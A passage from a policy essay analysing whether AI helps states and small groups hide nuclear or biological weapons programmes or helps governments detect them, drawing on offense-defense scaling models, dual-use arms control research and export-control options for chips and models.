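These arguments are stronger on access to AI than on what it achieves. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists about each stage of weapons development, from research to delivery. They concluded that AI's effect over the next five to ten years would be incremental rather than revolutionary. For nuclear weapons, they expected AI to make existing programmes more efficient but not to make many new ones possible. Their evidence is expert opinion, much of it from people who advise governments, and AI has advanced quickly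 since they collected it. But better models don't remove the main obstacles they identified, such as obtaining materials and facilities.

History also gives some reason to doubt that AI will favour hiding. Montgomery points out that earlier advances in technology left many more countries able to build a nuclear bomb, yet few have done so. The same AI that helps an engineer design centrifuge parts could help an analyst work out where someone is making them. However, Montgomery's argument depends on governments noticing the change and responding in time, and those who think AI favours hiding doubt that they will.

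### Why finders might gain more

The governments that search for secret programmes are far richer than most of the states that might start one. They have satellites, intercepted communications, financial records and informants, and the United States also has several of the leading AI companies. A proliferator can use AI to plan how to hide its programme, but it can't see the data those governments hold, so it can't properly test whether the plan works.

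Some of the gains for those searching for secret programmes came before the latest AI. Christopher Ford, a former US verification official, writes in New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena* that commercial satellite images and data analysis have greatly strengthened the study of weapons programmes from public sources. Better AI makes the growing collections of images and data more useful, because people could never go through them all.

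Analysts can also re-examine stored data years later. A satellite photograph or customs record from 2026 will still exist in 2036, when they may have much better software to examine it. A proliferator therefore has to hide from future tools as well as current ones. Even if it improves its methods later, it can't remove the record of an old purchase from another country's archive.

A proliferator has to conceal every stage of its programme, because a single mistake may be enough for a detector to find it. Suppose a programme leaves five traces, and detectors have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each one. They will notice at least one trace 67 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance for each trace to 30 per cent, their chance of noticing at least one rises to 83 per cent. To cancel out that gain, the proliferator would have to eliminate two of the five traces.

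But noticing a trace is only useful if someone understands it. AI might have helped American analysts recognise the Soviet biological test site in their photographs by comparing it with many other sites, but it would not have made governments act sooner against the Khan network.

People who use AI to search for secret weapons programmes also give their opponents something new to attack. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical study of computer security, compares how much an extra unit of AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. The defender may start with the advantage, but the attacker uses some of its AI to undermine the defender's. This can do more damage the more the defender depends on AI, so the defender's advantage can shrink as it spends more. Those hiding a weapons programme could similarly plant false records to mislead an agency's software. Keeping inspectors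 and informants who don't depend on the software would limit the damage.

### What happens when both sides invest more

AI may let both sides do more of what they already do, at lower cost. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders both expand their efforts, the growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

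Their example from computer security shows why. Suppose a program has 10 hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find x of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it has

x × (10 − x) / 10

usable flaws. If each side finds 2, the attacker has 1.6 on average. At 5 each it has 2.5, but at 8 each it is back to 1.6, and at 10 it has none. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them and there is little left to exploit.

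Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender must win wherever it has full coverage, and must have enough resources to cover every point fully. Until coverage is complete, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. An attack that fails at every point must also fail overall.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship can't completely surround itself with interceptors. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 20 per cent of the missiles get through, 10 missiles produce two hits and 100 produce 20, so more investment on both sides means more hits. Similarly, if AI increased the number of attempts at secret programmes while detectors caught the same share, the number that escaped detection would rise in proportion.

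Garfinkel and Dafoe did not study secret weapons programmes, and they left attacks with pathogens to later research. Applying their conditions to these programmes suggests that the nuclear and biological cases could develop differently. A country has a limited number of buildings, suppliers and power connections that could support an enrichment plant, and inspectors who get inside one can usually tell what it is. If AI made it easy to watch all of them, the search could eventually reach the stage that favours the defender, though inspectors would still need the right to enter suspicious buildings.

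Full coverage would achieve much less in biology, because searchers could monitor every laboratory in a country and still not know what the scientists meant to do with their results. The first condition is therefore not met, and more investment in the search might never give the finder the advantage.

### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments can inspect some technologies and not others. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and asked how easy it is to tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the rest of the economy use it.

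The first question determines how closely inspectors need to look, and the second determines how much unrelated information they might see. A government may let inspectors into an isolated enrichment plant but not into laboratories or computer systems that hold commercial and military secrets.

| | Specialised technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements are possible with limited inspection |
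| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: close inspection is necessary, and states can tolerate it | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones: the "dead zone" for arms control |

States have reached almost no arms control agreements on technologies in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, and its drafters deliberately left out verification. In a chapter of the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Volpe places AI models in the dead zone too. Like biotechnology, these models are hard to inspect because the same model can serve a drug company or a weapons laboratory, and examining how someone uses it could reveal much of their other work.

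Vaynman and Volpe's argument explains the contrast between nuclear and biological inspections better than the destructiveness of the weapons does, although they classified the technologies based on their own reading of each case and don't claim that technology decides everything.

It also suggests that AI could weaken nuclear monitoring. The more weapon design moves onto ordinary computers, the more of a nuclear programme will look like general computing, which states won't open to inspectors. Making uranium or plutonium would still need specialised plants, so inspectors would depend even more on finding those.

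One of Volpe's two alternatives for technologies that governments can't inspect is to control a narrow part that is easier to recognise. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of missiles and drones that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, which covered large military drones without restricting other drones. But the narrow part can become less important. By 2012 these limits applied to only 7 per cent of drone systems, and many of the drones used in Ukraine are converted commercial models.

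The other option is to restrict behaviour that everyone can observe. The United States has promoted a norm against destroying satellites in weapons tests, because the debris is visible to any country that tracks objects in orbit. In biology, this would mean agreeing on safe research practices and getting much better at tracing the source of an outbreak. Volpe admits that, under this approach, other states can respond to a violation only after it has done harm.

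### States and small groups

A state that wants nuclear weapons still has to produce fissile material, and AI helps searchers combine the traces this leaves. The evidence doesn't show that AI has given hiders the advantage in nuclear programmes. The most worrying case is a state that already has enriched uranium it can hide.

A small group is very unlikely to build its own enrichment plant or reactor, with or without AI. It would have to steal or buy fissile material, so guarding existing stocks matters more than searching for secret factories.

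AI is more likely to favour hiders in state biological programmes than in nuclear ones, because more of the work is research that looks legitimate. Investigators can use AI to search papers and purchases, but they would often reach the same ambiguous result faster.

Small groups have more difficulty with biological weapons than their access to information suggests. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several large biological attacks in the 1990s, and all of them failed. AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly help novices in the laboratory, although newer ones may do better. A group that overcame these problems would leave intelligence agencies very little to find, perhaps only a few purchases and some conversations with an AI model.

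The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity, and says that AI may increase it. That advantage is in the overall contest between causing outbreaks and protecting people from them, so it doesn't directly show whether secret programmes are becoming harder to find. In the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Nathan Paxton of NTI notes that many experts think biological weapons favour the attacker, that others think they favour the defender, and that nobody has the data to settle the matter.

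*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a reason to take the pessimists seriously. Defenders can usually hope to stay ahead by using better models than their attackers, but this may not be enough if defence is the harder task. Even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Defenders also lose their lead if everyone's models approach the same limit. Earlier detection and stronger public health measures are therefore worth having even in countries with the best AI.

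### Better detection, limits on AI, or fewer motives

Governments can improve detection, slow the spread of AI that helps proliferators, or give states fewer reasons to want weapons. Allison and Herzog's model allows a rough comparison of these options, but it is not a forecast. The table starts from their worst case, with the fastest AI and opportunistic attempts.

| Change to the worst case | Undetected attempts in ten years |
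|---|---|
| None | 1.44 |
| Large investment in detection | 0.90 |
| Concealment improves at the middle speed instead of the fastest | 0.36 |
| Both of these | 0.13 |
| Easier hiding no longer attracts extra attempts | 0.40 |
| Half as many attempts throughout | 0.72 |

The last figure is half the first, and the others come from the published results. In this scenario, slowing AI or removing the temptation to exploit it reduces the risk more than detection alone. If AI helps hiders only slowly, detection looks much better, because the large investment in it removes nearly all the risk. The table leaves out cost and feasibility, which differ between the options.

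#### Detection

Allison and Herzog propose a joint effort by governments, inspectorates and technology companies to develop detection tools and deploy them quickly. It would offer prizes and grants, and teams would look for new ways to hide a programme so that others could prepare for them. They also want the IAEA to review regularly whether new methods, such as wide-area sampling, are ready for use.

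This would be worthwhile under almost any assumption about AI, because better detection also helps against programmes that don't use it. But progress may be slow. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* says that diplomats discussing AI under the nuclear treaty have concentrated on the risk that using it to command nuclear weapons could cause escalation. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*, Herzog has suggested starting smaller, with a six-month pilot in which the United States and China would test whether AI can better protect civilian nuclear sites from theft and sabotage. That would do little to expose a secret state programme, but it could get the two governments used to working together.

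#### Limits on chips and models

Advanced AI chips are a narrow, recognisable part of a technology that is otherwise hard to control. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would also have required licences to export the weights, or core files, of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

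Chip controls mainly target the military and AI industry of China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so their effect on a new proliferator would be indirect. They could slow the training of powerful models outside a few countries, but running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training it. As models become more efficient, a state will also need fewer chips to get the same help, so the controls could become less effective, as the drone limits did.

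Controls on models have to come before release, because no government can recall every copy once a developer publishes a model's weights. Allison and Herzog want export control agreements to cover open models that someone could adapt for weapons work. But a rule strict enough to be effective would also keep useful models from scientists and companies in countries that have done nothing wrong. China would also have to agree, since many of the strongest open models come from there.

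Narrower limits are easier to justify. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, withhold the most hazardous biological training data, and watch for suspicious use of the models they run themselves. These measures work best against small groups, because a government with its own scientists and computers can get around many of them.

#### Motives

Biological technology is hard to keep from states that have money and trained scientists. In the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane therefore recommend different strategies for states and non-state groups. They would deny groups the materials, equipment and skills they need, because groups have fewer resources and some want catastrophe for its own sake. They would give states more to lose than to gain from biological weapons, by making research more open, attacks easier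 to trace and penalties clearer.

The same logic applies to nuclear weapons. Bajema and Zarka stress that a greater ability to build a weapon doesn't automatically lead a state to build one. Security guarantees from an ally, better relations with a rival or credible promises of sanctions relief can all reduce the number of attempts. Unlike better detection, these measures work whether or not AI has made programmes easier to hide.

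The number of states tempted by nuclear weapons could rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and Allison and Herzog's model holds the political background constant. Semafor's *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Poland's president called for the country to pursue its own nuclear capabilities in response to Russia, while Estonia and Latvia were open to French proposals for a European deterrent. These are public debates among allies, not evidence of secret programmes.
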